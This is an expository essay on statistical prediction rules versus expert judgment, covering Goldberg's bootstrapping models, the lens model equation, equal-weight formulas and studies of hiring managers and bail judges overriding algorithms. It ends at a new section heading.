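The rule gives everyone in the group a 70% chance of recovery. Its squared error is 0.3² = 0.09 for each of the 70% who recover and 0.7² = 0.49 for each of the 30% who don't, which averages to 0.21. If an expert splits the group on a meaningless hunch, her average error is 0.04 higher than the rule's. If the split reflects something real that the records leave out, her average error is 0.04 lower.

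She can also be partly right. If the halves recover at 80% and 60%, she has spotted a real difference but claimed one twice as large, and her average squared error is 0.21, the same as the rule's. Forecasts of 0.8 and 0.6 would have lowered it to 0.20. An expert has to get the size of an insight roughly right to gain from it, and people who think about Julie's grades the way most do will tend to overstate it.

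Experts are most tempted to explain each case when much of the outcome is luck. Whether a man breaks his parole may depend on which old friends he meets in his first days out, which nobody can put in a file. When Dawes reported that a formula's correlation with graduate students' later ratings was about .4, against .2 for the admissions committee, a dean replied, "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes answered that explaining 16% of the variation is better than explaining 4%, and asked why anyone assumed that the other 84% was predictable. A rule can predict the same rate for everyone in a group, while an expert who tries to explain the remaining variation is often dividing the group at random.

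### What the argument takes for granted

The proof applies only to recorded data. An expert with information unavailable to the rule may predict better than the rule, as in the last row of the table. The proof also requires a short list of possible outcomes, which Meehl's question had.

Both sides must also accept the score, and a different score can change the best prediction. If the score is the number of correct yes-or-no forecasts, the best choice for the same group is to predict recovery for everyone, which is right 70% of the time. But if wrongly predicting recovery carries a penalty of 4 and wrongly predicting no recovery carries a penalty of 1, predicting recovery for everyone gives an average penalty of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 per patient, while predicting no recovery for everyone gives only 0.7. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that whoever chooses the measure also determines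 the best action.

Real rules also fall short of the ideal one in the proof. Burgess's 21 yes-or-no facts allow about two million combinations, but he had records of only 3,000 men, so most combinations would have had no men in them. He therefore treated all men with the same total as alike. Because of such shortcuts, an expert could do better than the actual rule even with the same data, and only a trial can show whether she does.

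### Is the contest rigged?

Recht calls the contest "a rigged game" and says statistical rules win it "almost by definition". Meehl defended the contest by arguing that there is no other way to find out who is right. If a clinician says that a patient is different, or that he feels surer than usual, somebody has to count how often he is right when he says so. An expert who notices a rare, decisive fact gets full credit for it in such a count.

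Meehl has the stronger argument. Experts and rules are both judged on their average results, and an expert with real extra knowledge would win on that measure. Experts in most of the studies did have extra information, so they could have won, but they rarely did. Many of the rules were also crude, with weights chosen in advance, so Recht's proof about the best possible rule didn't guarantee their success. The evidence that ordinary rules are usually good enough comes from the studies.

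Katsikopoulos, Pachur and colleagues (2008), in *From Meehl to Fast and Frugal Heuristics (and Back)*, point out that researchers often gave the formula a short list of useful predictors but left the clinicians to find them in a much larger file. The formula therefore benefited from somebody's knowledge of the field. This doesn't help a clinician competing with the formula, since a hospital can use the same short list, but part of the credit for the rules' success belongs to the people who chose the predictors.

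Recht's more serious complaint is that these comparisons cover only problems whose outcomes somebody can record and score, while doctors and judges often consider benefits that no score includes. A parole board that counts only new offences gives no credit for the years a harmless man spends at home instead of in prison. Adding those years to the score would help, but some benefits are hard to record. Recht also argues, rightly, that people care more about their own case than about the average. But a patient who faces a decision once still has reason to prefer the method that is right more often, unless someone can tell which cases it gets wrong.

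### When the population changes

In practice, the weakest assumption is that new cases will resemble old ones. Suppose a rule was built when 90% of a group recovered, and the rate has since fallen to 70%. The rule still predicts 0.9, so its mean squared error is 0.25, no better than that of the expert with the meaningless hunch. A doctor who has noticed the change and predicts 0.7 will do better.

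Recht's biggest practical worry about statistical rules is that populations can change faster than anyone updates the rules. Technology companies call the resulting loss of accuracy staleness and constantly retrain their systems to prevent it. But medical risk assessments, Recht writes, may stay the same for decades even though they stop being effective within a few years. How fast a rule loses accuracy depends on the subject, and the formulas for managers' jobs held up much better because the work changed little.

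Dawes and colleagues reply that a rule's owners can adjust its weights as results come in, and do so more systematically than most clinicians learn from their own results. They cite a 1980 study by Donald Rubin on combining college grades and an admissions test to predict performance at 82 law schools over three years. Rubin moved each school's weights part of the way towards the average for all the schools, which kept some of the school's own history but limited the effect of one odd year. On new data, these weights generally predicted better than either the school's own weights from the year before or the average weights for all the schools.

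A rule can be updated only as fast as outcomes arrive. A law school has first-year grades within a year, but a score for the ten-year risk of a disease takes a decade to check fully. Meanwhile, a doctor who knows that the patients have changed can warn whoever maintains the score, and Meehl's conditions allow the rule to use that information too. Recht adds that if the new patients have nothing in common with the old ones, neither the doctor nor the rule can predict their outcomes.

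## Can a model of a judge be more accurate than the judge?

A formula that copies an expert's judgments is usually a little more accurate than the expert, even though it is built only from those judgments and not from how the cases turned out. It does better because it applies the expert's general way of weighing the facts consistently. The expert's exact weights matter less than one might think, though, and a formula that gives every fact equal weight is often more accurate still.

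Psychologists call this method bootstrapping, though it is unrelated to the statistical resampling method of the same name. It is most useful when nobody has recorded the outcomes needed to build an actuarial rule.

### How to copy a clinician

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) gives the example of a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who has to judge from a phone call how likely the caller is to attempt suicide. He can reliably note the caller's sex, education and past attempts, and whether a weapon is available, but he only occasionally learns what happened to a caller. Suppose his judgments correlate .40 with the actual outcomes. Like other judges, he is inconsistent, and removing that random error would make him more accurate without any outcome data or new knowledge about suicide.

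To build a model of a judge, a researcher asks the judge to rate a set of cases, each described by the same list of numbers. A standard regression then finds the weights on those numbers that best reproduce the judge's ratings. Those weights are the model, and anyone can apply them to new cases. Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, proposed this method in 1923 for studying how judges graded corn.

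The model can also lose some of the judge's insight. If the judge rightly treats two facts together as more alarming than the sum of their parts, a weighted sum will miss that. The model is more accurate than the judge only if removing the judge's error improves accuracy more than losing this insight reduces it.

Goldberg tested this on data that Meehl had collected. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists, some much more experienced than others, had looked at 861 patients' scores on the 11 scales of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. The patients came from seven hospitals and clinics. The psychologists had to judge whether each patient was psychotic, meaning out of touch with reality, or neurotic, meaning disturbed but still in touch with it. They gave their answers on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

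Meehl had picked this task because clinicians believed that it depended on the pattern of the scores. If they were right, a formula that just added up separate scores should have done badly. Goldberg fitted one such formula to each clinician's ratings. He used the patients' actual diagnoses only afterwards, to see whether the clinician or the formula was more accurate.

### The lens model equation

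Goldberg also worked out when a model should win. He started from the lens model, a framework based on the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, in which a judge can see the outcome only indirectly, through a set of facts. The lens model equation, in a form that Tucker published in 1964, splits a judge's validity into parts:

*r*ₐ = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

- *r*ₐ is the judge's validity, the correlation between the verdicts and the outcomes.
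- *R*ₑ is how closely the best possible weighted sum of the facts follows the outcomes.
- *R*ₛ is how closely a weighted sum of the facts can follow the judge's verdicts.
- *G* is the correlation between those two weighted sums. It is high when the judge's weights have much the same effect as the best ones.
- *C* is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive when the judge has picked up something valid that a weighted sum of the listed facts misses.

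The first term of the equation is the accuracy a judge gets from weighing the listed facts. The second term is the accuracy from anything else, such as a real pattern among the facts or information that isn't on the list.

The model of the judge is itself a weighted sum, so for the model *R*ₛ is exactly 1 and the second half of the equation vanishes. Its validity is therefore:

*r*ₘ = *G* × *R*ₑ

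Subtracting the judge's validity from the model's gives the advantage of the model:

*r*ₘ − *r*ₐ = *G* × *R*ₑ × (1 − *R*ₛ) − *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

The model is more accurate than the judge when the first term, the accuracy it gains by being consistent, is larger than the second, the accuracy it loses by using only the weighted sum. If *C* is zero, the model of any judge with some validity is more accurate than that judge, unless the judge already behaves exactly like a formula. As *R*ₛ approaches 1, the judge and the model become nearly the same, so it hardly matters which one a clinic uses.

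Across all 861 patients, the averages for Goldberg's clinicians were .68 for *G*, .46 for *R*ₑ, .77 for *R*ₛ and .08 for *C*. The typical model's validity was therefore .68 × .46 = .31. The typical clinician got .31 × .77 = .24 from weighing the scores and .08 × .89 × .64 = .05 from everything else. The total of .29 differs from the actual average of .28 because it is calculated from rounded averages. The model gained about .07 in validity from consistency and lost about .05 by leaving out the clinicians' real insight. With the other values unchanged, *C* would have had to be about .13 for the clinicians to match the model.

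An *R*ₛ of .77 means that a weighted sum doesn't fully reproduce the clinicians' judgments. The departures may be random error, or they may come from clinicians reading patterns in the same way every time, and the equation can't separate the two. It shows only how much predictive value the departures had overall. In this task they had some, but not enough to make the clinicians more accurate than the model.

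### How the 29 models did

Of the 29 models, 25 (86%) were more accurate than the clinician they copied, and 28 were at least as accurate if differences too small to show in the second decimal place count as ties. The gains in validity were small, averaging .03 and reaching .07 at most. A bad judge's model was still bad, as with the least accurate clinician, whose validity was .14 and whose model's was .16.

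Goldberg then tested the models on new cases by fitting each one to some of the patients and comparing its accuracy with the clinician's on the others. Models fitted to half the patients were more accurate than the clinician 86% of the time. That fell to 79% for models fitted to a seventh of the patients (123) and 72% for those fitted to a tenth (86). At the hospital where the clinicians were most accurate, all 29 models beat their clinicians when fitted to the full 200 patients, but only 62% did when fitted to 33 patients and tested on the rest. A formula with 11 weights fitted to 33 cases picks up a lot of the judge's random error along with the judge's approach.

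The models didn't do better everywhere. In one of the seven settings the typical clinician was clearly ahead, with a validity of .20 against .13. Over all the patients, the ranking was:

| Method | Correlation with diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Best possible weighted sum of all 11 scores | .46 |
| Goldberg's 1965 formula | .44 |
| Most accurate model of a clinician | .43 |
| Most accurate clinician | .39 |
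| Average rating of all 29 clinicians | .35 |
| Model of that average | .33 |
| Typical model of a clinician | .31 |
| Typical clinician | .28 |
| Least accurate model of a clinician | .16 |
| Least accurate clinician | .14 |

The 1965 formula is an actuarial rule a clerk could work out on paper. It adds three of the scores (lie, paranoia and schizophrenia) and subtracts two (hysteria and psychasthenia, an old word for anxious and obsessive traits). None of the 29 clinicians matched its accuracy, and Dawes wrote in 1979 that neither he nor Goldberg knew of any judge who had. He also knew of one hospital, in Ann Arbor, that had tried the formula but stopped using it because it made obvious errors.

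Replacing a typical clinician with a model of that clinician's judgments raised validity from .28 to .31, while using the actuarial formula raised it to .44. A rule built from outcome data is therefore preferable, and Goldberg recommended modeling the judge ("bootstrapping") only when no such data are available.

### Averaging the judges instead

The average of all 29 clinicians' ratings had a validity of .35, better than the typical clinician or the typical model. A model of that average was no better, with a validity of .33. Clinicians have their bad days at different times, so most of the random error had already cancelled out when Goldberg averaged the ratings.

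The lens model equation shows this. For the average rating, *R*ₛ was .89, up from .77, so a model had much less inconsistency to remove. *C* was also higher, at .13 instead of .08, probably because averaging reduced the noise in whatever real pattern-reading the clinicians shared. A model of the average gained about .04 from consistency and lost about .05 by leaving out that pattern-reading.

Goldberg concluded that pooling several judges may generally improve accuracy more than modelling one, but pooling requires every judge to rate every case. Where that is too expensive, he suggested having the group rate a sample of cases, fitting a model to their average ratings and then using the model. It would be slightly less accurate than the group but more accurate than the typical clinician, and it would free the clinicians for other work. Averaging only a few judges leaves much of their random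 error in place, so a model might still help. A 1967 study by Cooke found that the average of six experts was more reliable than any one of them, but it couldn't determine whether a model of that average would be more accurate.

A model of the best clinician alone would be better still, and might rival the actuarial formula. But without outcomes, nobody knows who the best clinician is. Goldberg tried two ways of guessing. How closely a formula could reproduce a clinician's ratings was unrelated to the clinician's accuracy. Agreement with the group was more informative, but it didn't identify the best judge. Models of clinicians who agreed closely with the group did about as well as the group, while models of those who disagreed were either much better or much worse. Keeping only the judges who agree with each other therefore excludes the worst ones and probably the best ones too. Neither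 averaging nor modelling removes a mistake that all the judges make.

### Do the judge's weights matter?

In 1971 Dawes argued that bootstrapping works because experts follow valid principles, but follow them poorly, and a formula extracts those principles. A year later, in a talk called *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972), he said, "I was wrong." He had begun to wonder whether any weighted sum would do as well, even one not based on the expert's judgments.

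To find out, he asked a research assistant to have a computer pick the weights at random. The only constraint was that each fact had to count in the right direction, so that better grades, for example, could never lower a student's predicted success. The computer generated 10,000 random models for each of several prediction problems. Dawes and Corrigan published the comparison in 1974, and Dawes later summarised it in figures like these, all of them correlations with the outcome:

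| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
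| Values of ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | not given |

The first row is Goldberg's study. In the next two, graduate students predicted the first-year grades of 90 other graduate students from ten facts about each, such as test scores and classmates' ratings. The fourth is the Oregon admissions study that led the dean to remark that twice nothing is nothing. The last is a 1961 laboratory task in which people learned to estimate the value of an ellipse from its size, shape and greyness.

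Bootstrapping improved on the judges in all five cases. But random weights did better than the judges' own weights in three cases and worse in two, by only .01 in one of those. A random model is just as consistent as a model of a judge, so any difference between them must come from the judge's sense of which facts matter most, which on average added nothing.

Equal-weight models were more accurate than the models of the judges in every comparison. Only 5 of Goldberg's 29 clinicians, and none of the Illinois students, were more accurate than the equal-weight model.

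Dawes concluded that the trick is to know "what variables to look at and then know how to add." Choosing the variables still requires experts, as it did with the pathologists' slides.

A study of hiring decisions doesn't support the idea that professionals choose better weights than the students who predicted grades. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, compared experts with several weighting schemes in three samples covering 847 cases. Random weights, applied in the same way to everyone, reliably outperformed the experts. In two of the three samples, the experts were no more accurate than one would expect from completely random weighting.

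### Why rough weights are good enough

Suppose the best prediction of success at university counts test scores twice as heavily as grades, with both on the same scale, and a judge does the reverse. Even with this serious mistake, the judge's totals correlate .80 with the best ones if test scores and grades are uncorrelated. Most students near the top on one total will also be near the top on the other.

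In the lens model equation, this correlation is *G*, and a model's validity is *G* × *R*ₑ. A model of this judge would therefore have 80% of the best possible validity, and equal weights would have 95%. Students with high grades also tend to have high scores, which makes the weights matter even less. If grades and scores correlate .50, the percentages rise to 93% for the judge's reversed weights and 98% for equal weights.

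Small departures from the best weights hardly change the result, which decision theorists call a flat maximum. The error added by a wrong weight grows with the square of the mistake, so small mistakes add almost nothing. Dawes gave an example in which a single fact correlates .71 with an outcome. Someone who uses the correct correlation to predict the outcome has an average squared error of about .50, compared with about .59 for someone whose estimate of the correlation is .30 too high or too low.

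Equal weights beat the typical random model for the same reason that the combined judgment of 29 clinicians beats the typical clinician's. Averaging cancels out individual errors, and equal weights are the average of all the possible random models.

Because equal weights can't overfit, they can even beat weights fitted to real outcomes, as they did in three rows of the table. Dawes's rule of thumb was that fitted weights become worth using once there are 15 or 20 cases for each fact in the formula.

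Two of his examples show how crude such a rule can be. In the first, he predicted how happy couples would say they were by subtracting how often they argued from how often they made love. Among 42 couples in Missouri, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they made love, while only 2 of the 30 happy ones did. The second example was a choice with no recorded outcomes to learn from. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, and civil liberties groups objected. Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, then had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on how well they stopped an attacker, avoided serious injury and avoided harm to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree how much each aim should count, so the researchers counted them equally. The city adopted the resulting choice, a bullet that stopped people more effectively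 than the old one and was less likely to injure them.

Weights matter more when the facts are negatively correlated. If test scores and grades had a correlation of −.50, so that strong test-takers tended to have poor grades, the judge with the reversed weights would reach only half the best possible validity. Weighting a fact in the wrong direction can lower validity even more.

Including too many facts can also hurt. In Goldberg's data, weighting all 11 scores equally gave a validity of .34, compared with .46 for the best weights. His 1965 formula also used equal weights but reached .44 by leaving out six of the scores. In that task, choosing which scores to leave out mattered much more than fine-tuning the weights of the rest. That choice is hard to make without knowing the outcomes.

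### The loan officers who beat their models

By 1979 Dawes knew of only one published study in which bootstrapping had failed, Libby's study of bankruptcy prediction. In it, 43 loan officers judged firms from five financial ratios they had requested. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, while models of the officers classified 72% correctly, and 77% of the officers beat their own model. Libby suggested that the officers might have been highly skilled and the outcome unusually clear-cut.

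Goldberg's alternative explanation was that many of the ratios were very unevenly spread, with most firms close together and a few far from the rest. A weighted sum gives a step from 1 to 2 the same effect as a step from 9 to 10, so a handful of extreme firms can distort the fit. A loan officer is unlikely to weigh the two steps equally. Goldberg rescaled the ratios to even out the spread and refitted the models, and this time 72% of them beat their officers.

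Goldberg made this correction after seeing the failure, so it is weaker evidence for bootstrapping in general. Still, rescaling skewed figures is routine, and the episode shows that a model can fail because it copies the judge poorly. The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, would generally have beaten both the officers and their models. It classified 80% of the firms correctly, and only 9 of the 43 officers did better.

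### How often does it work?

Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, combined the results of earlier studies with psychologically plausible assumptions about how judges behave. He found that bootstrapping should improve judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions, so people can use it even when they have no outcomes to check it against. He didn't find general conditions under which it would beat equal weights.

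Armstrong's *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (2001) reviewed the evidence for forecasters and found that models of experts often produced decisions and predictions similar to the experts' own. Three studies had found that companies made better production decisions with such models.

Two later meta-analyses compared the accuracy of judges with that of models of them. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected lens model results for 259 tasks, with almost 320,000 individual judgments. (The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks.) The average validity was .55 for the judges and .64 for the models. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, were more selective, looking for tasks close to real decisions and excluding studies in which people got feedback during the task. This left 52 tasks from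 35 studies, and the models were more accurate than the judges in 42 of the tasks.

| Average gain in validity from using the model | Karelaia and Hogarth | Kaufmann and Wittmann |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | .09 | .07 |
| Novices | .11 | .12 |
| Experts | .01 | .03 |
| Objective criterion | not given | .08 |
| Test score as criterion | not given | .07 |
| Another person's judgment as criterion | not given | .03 |

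The first average is probably too high. Most of the tasks in the larger collection were laboratory exercises, and many of the papers did not report *C*. Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero in those cases, which was reasonable for tasks that experimenters had built from simple sums. But when *C* is zero, the equation guarantees that the model is more accurate than the judge. The average gain in field studies was .06.

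Models of experts were barely more accurate than the experts in either collection, which the lens model equation may explain. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, the average *C* was .17 for experts and .03 for novices. Experts were using something valid that the weighted sums in their models left out. Some of this may have been information the researchers never recorded. Where judges had to find or assess the facts themselves, *C* was .13, and the gain from using a model was half as large as where the researchers supplied the facts.

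Experts were harder to improve by this method, but their average validity was lower, at .49 compared with .56 for novices. The experts also had less predictable tasks, and once Karelaia and Hogarth allowed for that, expertise made no clear difference to accuracy.

Kaufmann and Wittmann's results are less conclusive about expertise. When they corrected for measurement error and similar problems, the average gain rose from .07 to .23 and was slightly larger for experts than for novices. The corrected figures cover somewhat fewer tasks. They also assume error-free measurement, so a clinic or employer should expect gains closer to the uncorrected figures. Only one study in the collection tested experts and novices on the same tasks, which were weather forecasts, and its models were exactly as accurate as the forecasters.

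Kaufmann and Wittmann also found that bootstrapping did best when the criterion was an objective fact, such as a bankruptcy or a temperature. They hadn't expected this, because people usually get clearer feedback on objective outcomes and so should need less help. One possible reason is that when the criterion is other people's judgments, random error in those judgments makes any gap between two methods look smaller.

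The evidence for bootstrapping is weakest for subjective criteria, where accuracy is measured against another person's opinion. The figure for these criteria is too uncertain to support a strong conclusion, because it comes from only four tasks and the true gain could plausibly lie anywhere between −.19 and .25. In the largest of the four, 40 family doctors decided whether to prescribe an antidepressant, and the researchers compared their decisions with those of an expert on the treatment guidelines. The doctors scored .05 higher than their models.

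### Borrowing a model from somewhere else

A model of a judge has little to draw on when the judge knows little about the cases. Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied one way around this in *Improving out-of-population prediction*. For example, a company opening its first shop abroad has no sales figures for the new country, but it has a model that works at home. Its forecaster can look at the home model's prediction for a similar shop, adjust it using what they know about the new market, and repeat this for many cases. The company can then fit a new model to these estimates.

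To test the idea, the researchers asked 1,440 people in the United States to estimate the average high temperature in each month of the year for one city in the United States, one elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, and one in the Southern Hemisphere. Some participants, chosen at random, could first pick one of 18 large American cities and see its temperatures over the year. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to each person's 12 estimates for a city and used the curve in place of the estimates.

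Seeing an American city's temperatures reduced the average error from 16.1 to 12.7 degrees Fahrenheit. Replacing people's estimates with the curve reduced the error by about another 0.6 degrees for those who saw the temperatures, and by 0.75 degrees for those who didn't. Seeing the temperatures helped most for other American cities, where it cut the error by nearly 5 degrees, and least in the Southern Hemisphere, where it cut the error by 2. The curves made no clear difference for American cities and helped most in the Southern Hemisphere, where people's guesses were worst.

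The curves probably worked by smoothing out random errors. Averaging each month's estimate with those of neighboring months had a similar effect. The test of the curves was easier than Goldberg's, because the researchers scored each curve on the same 12 months they had fitted it to, rather than on a new city.

A smooth curve can't correct a mistake that runs through all 12 estimates. If somebody believes that July is midsummer in Sydney, the curve will still put the hottest weather in the middle of winter. For the Southern Hemisphere, most people's adjustments to the American temperatures they had chosen made little difference, but participants who did well on a weather quiz allowed for the reversed seasons and greatly improved on those temperatures.

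## When should a person override the rule?

A person should rarely override a good rule, and mainly when they know a plain fact that the rule leaves out and that almost decides the outcome. Experts who are free to override usually do it too often, and in most settings researchers have studied, following the rule would have worked better. But a small minority of bail judges in one American city made better decisions than the algorithm that advised them, and child-welfare staff elsewhere often disregarded risk scores that a computer fault had made wrong.

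### The professor's broken leg

The best-known example of a justified override comes from Meehl's 1954 book. A sociologist has an equation that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given night, based on his age, academic field and how introverted he is. Tonight it gives a 90% chance that he will go. Then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken his leg, and no sensible person would stick with the equation after hearing that.

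The equation leaves out broken legs because they are rare. Someone who followed a few hundred professors for a year might see only a handful of broken legs, too few to estimate a weight, and many other rare events could keep a professor at home. Any rule built from records will therefore miss some decisive facts, which a person can supply.

Clinicians liked this example because almost every patient has something unusual about them. But Meehl thought most of the exceptions clinicians make are nothing like a broken leg. A broken leg is an objective fact that an X-ray can confirm. It almost certainly keeps a person at home, whether introvert or extrovert, so nobody has to work out how it combines with the other facts. The prediction also doesn't depend on any doubtful theory.

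A psychologist might sense that a patient is secretly hostile to his father, and so reject a formula's prediction that he will do well in therapy. She could be right, but she has much less reason to be confident than the sociologist does. A colleague might not see the hostility. Plenty of hostile people do well in therapy, and whether the hostility matters may depend on the therapist, the patient's marriage and much else. The psychologist also needs a theory that many psychologists reject, both to infer the hostility from the patient's manner and to predict the outcome from the hostility.

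Facts of this weaker kind are always easy to find. Meehl (1973), in *Why I Do Not Attend Case Conferences*, pointed out that over several hours of casual observation almost anyone will do a few things that fit almost any trait. He also thought that staff in psychiatric meetings were bad at telling strong evidence from weak. At one meeting, the presiding psychiatrist argued that a patient probably had schizophrenia, partly because of her personality test and partly because she had hallucinated for several minutes that a Ku Klux Klansman was in her living room, threatening her with a knife. The staff listened respectfully when a nurse objected that she had had an imaginary companion as a little girl.

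### How often an override has to be right

With only two possible outcomes, an override reverses the rule's prediction, so it is right exactly when the rule was wrong. If a person makes *n* overrides and a share *h* of them are right, the number of correct predictions changes by:

*n* × *h* − *n* × (1 − *h*) = *n* × (2*h* − 1)

This is positive only if *h* is more than half. Here is what happens to a rule that is right in 75 of 100 cases:

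| What the person does | Rule's errors corrected | New errors added | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| Overrides 20 cases at random | 5 | 15 | 65 |
| Overrides 20 and is right in 8 | 8 | 12 | 71 |
| Overrides 5 and is right in 4 | 4 | 1 | 78 |

The person in the third row has some skill, because she caught eight of the rule's mistakes where random picking would have caught about five. She will have eight real successes to remember, but she also made 12 correct predictions wrong.

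The more accurate a rule is, the fewer overrides can improve its results. If a rule is right in 95 of 100 cases, it makes five mistakes. Anyone who overrides it more than ten times will make the results worse, however skilled they are, because they will change more correct predictions than wrong ones.

The threshold of one half applies when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If missing a suicidal patient is four times as bad as taking a needless precaution, overriding a prediction of "safe" is worthwhile when the override is right more than one time in five, unless the rule's cut-off already accounts for this difference. With more than two outcomes, an override can replace one wrong answer with another, so the person only has to be right more often than the rule in the cases they change.

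### Experts who could see the rule's answer

Psychologists have tested overrides by showing experts the rule's answer and letting them use it as they liked. Dawes, Faust and Meehl describe one test that used Goldberg's formula for telling psychosis from neurosis, which was right about 70% of the time. Researchers first trained a group of judges on 300 patients' test profiles, with the correct diagnosis on the back of each. After 4,000 practice judgments, none of the judges had matched the formula's accuracy. The researchers then gave some of them, including all the experts, the formula's diagnosis for each patient. These judges generally became a little more accurate, but every one of them would have done better by always copying the formula.

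In a similar test in 1984, Leli and Filskov had clinicians use intelligence test results to identify patients whose brain function was getting progressively worse.

| | Without the rule's answer | With the rule's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced clinicians | 58% | 75% |
| Inexperienced clinicians | 63% | 68% |
| Rule alone, on new cases | | 83% |

Seeing the rule's answer helped the experienced clinicians much more, and the size of the gain seemed to depend on how much clinicians relied on it. The experienced clinicians were still eight percentage points less accurate than the rule, so for every 100 patients, their overrides introduced eight more errors than they corrected.

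In 1989 Dawes and his co-authors concluded that clinicians who are free to override the rule find too many exceptions. They thought that more cautious clinicians might do better than the rule alone, but said that nobody had studied this adequately. In the experiments that allowed overrides, clinicians had no information that the rule lacked, whereas experts at work usually have more. The clinicians therefore had little chance of finding a "broken leg," a rare fact that justifies overriding the rule.

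### Hiring managers

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that were filling simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms had begun using an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. They encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred. The main measure of success was how long new workers stayed, because the median worker left after 99 days and the firms paid for several weeks of training. After a location introduced the test, its new hires stayed about 25% longer.

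The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one from the same pool went unhired, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. They then divided the count by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made with that pool. In data covering 445 managers and 91,000 hires, this rate averaged 22%.

Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation (about ten percentage points) above average, the people they hired stayed 6% to 7% less time. The test also helped less at locations that made many exceptions, and its benefit was less than half the usual size where the exception rate was one standard deviation above average.

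The study was observational, and some of the exceptions may have been only apparent. The firms' records don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green applicant had declined would appear to have made an exception. But the result held when the researchers looked only at pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. The managers also didn't seem to be accepting shorter stays in exchange for better work. Among the hires with data on output per hour, about a quarter of the total, managers who made more exceptions didn't hire noticeably more productive people.

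Some applicants whom a manager passed over were hired at the same place in a later month. This allowed a more direct check on whether the exceptions were wise, by comparing how long these applicants stayed with how long the people hired ahead of them did. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer than the reds. Passed-over greens also stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that difference could be chance. The comparison leaves out everyone who was never hired, so it can't show how good the average rejected applicant was.

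Hoffman and colleagues warn against applying their results to every employer. Judgment may be more useful when hiring for skilled jobs or jobs that involve teamwork. The managers in their study also didn't usually supervise the people they hired, which gave them few chances to learn from their mistakes.

### Bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city, where 62 bail judges decided whether defendants went free before trial. The law let judges consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. An algorithm scored both risks from 1 to 6 and recommended detaining anyone with the top score for a new arrest, about 16% of defendants. The judges released 54% of these defendants and detained 12% of the rest, overriding the algorithm in 18% of all cases.

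As in the Pennsylvania parole study, nobody can find out how the people who stayed locked up would have behaved if released. But the court's shift system in effect assigned defendants to judges at random, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. Their cases show roughly how such defendants behave when almost all of them go free. The researchers used these cases to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the city had followed the algorithm.

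They also compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. A judge who overrode the algorithm only to release more people would therefore do as well as it did. She would do worse only if she was worse at choosing whom to release.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance. These estimates depend on the extrapolation from lenient judges, but they were similar with other extrapolation methods and with narrower definitions of misconduct.

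The good judges were hard to recognise. Their politics and years of experience were similar to those of the other judges, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, in cases that looked much the same on the facts it used, whereas the better hiring managers made fewer exceptions.

The better judges differed in how they used facts outside the algorithm. In a survey, they said they gave weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. They also overreacted after hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. They then detained more low-risk people, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

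Angelova and colleagues also modeled the judges' decisions using only the facts the algorithm had, much as Goldberg had done with clinicians. The weaker judges did worse than the models of their own decisions, the usual result of bootstrapping. The skilled judges did better than theirs, so they must have been using something valid that the models lacked.

Much of that information was in a written report, which the judges generally used to make up their minds before the hearing. The report included the algorithm's scores along with details the algorithm didn't use, such as homelessness or a pretrial officer's warning that the defendant was a threat to a witness. The city could try adding such facts to the algorithm, which might remove some of the good judges' advantage.

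Whether judges override a recommendation depends on more than what they know. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive a recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright thinks the recommendation may change the consequences of a decision for the judge. A judge who releases someone against advice is presumably easier to blame if things go wrong. Elections seem to have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a contested election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, then went back to normal soon afterwards. The extra compliance did little good, since misconduct hardly changed.

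### Probation officers and structured judgment

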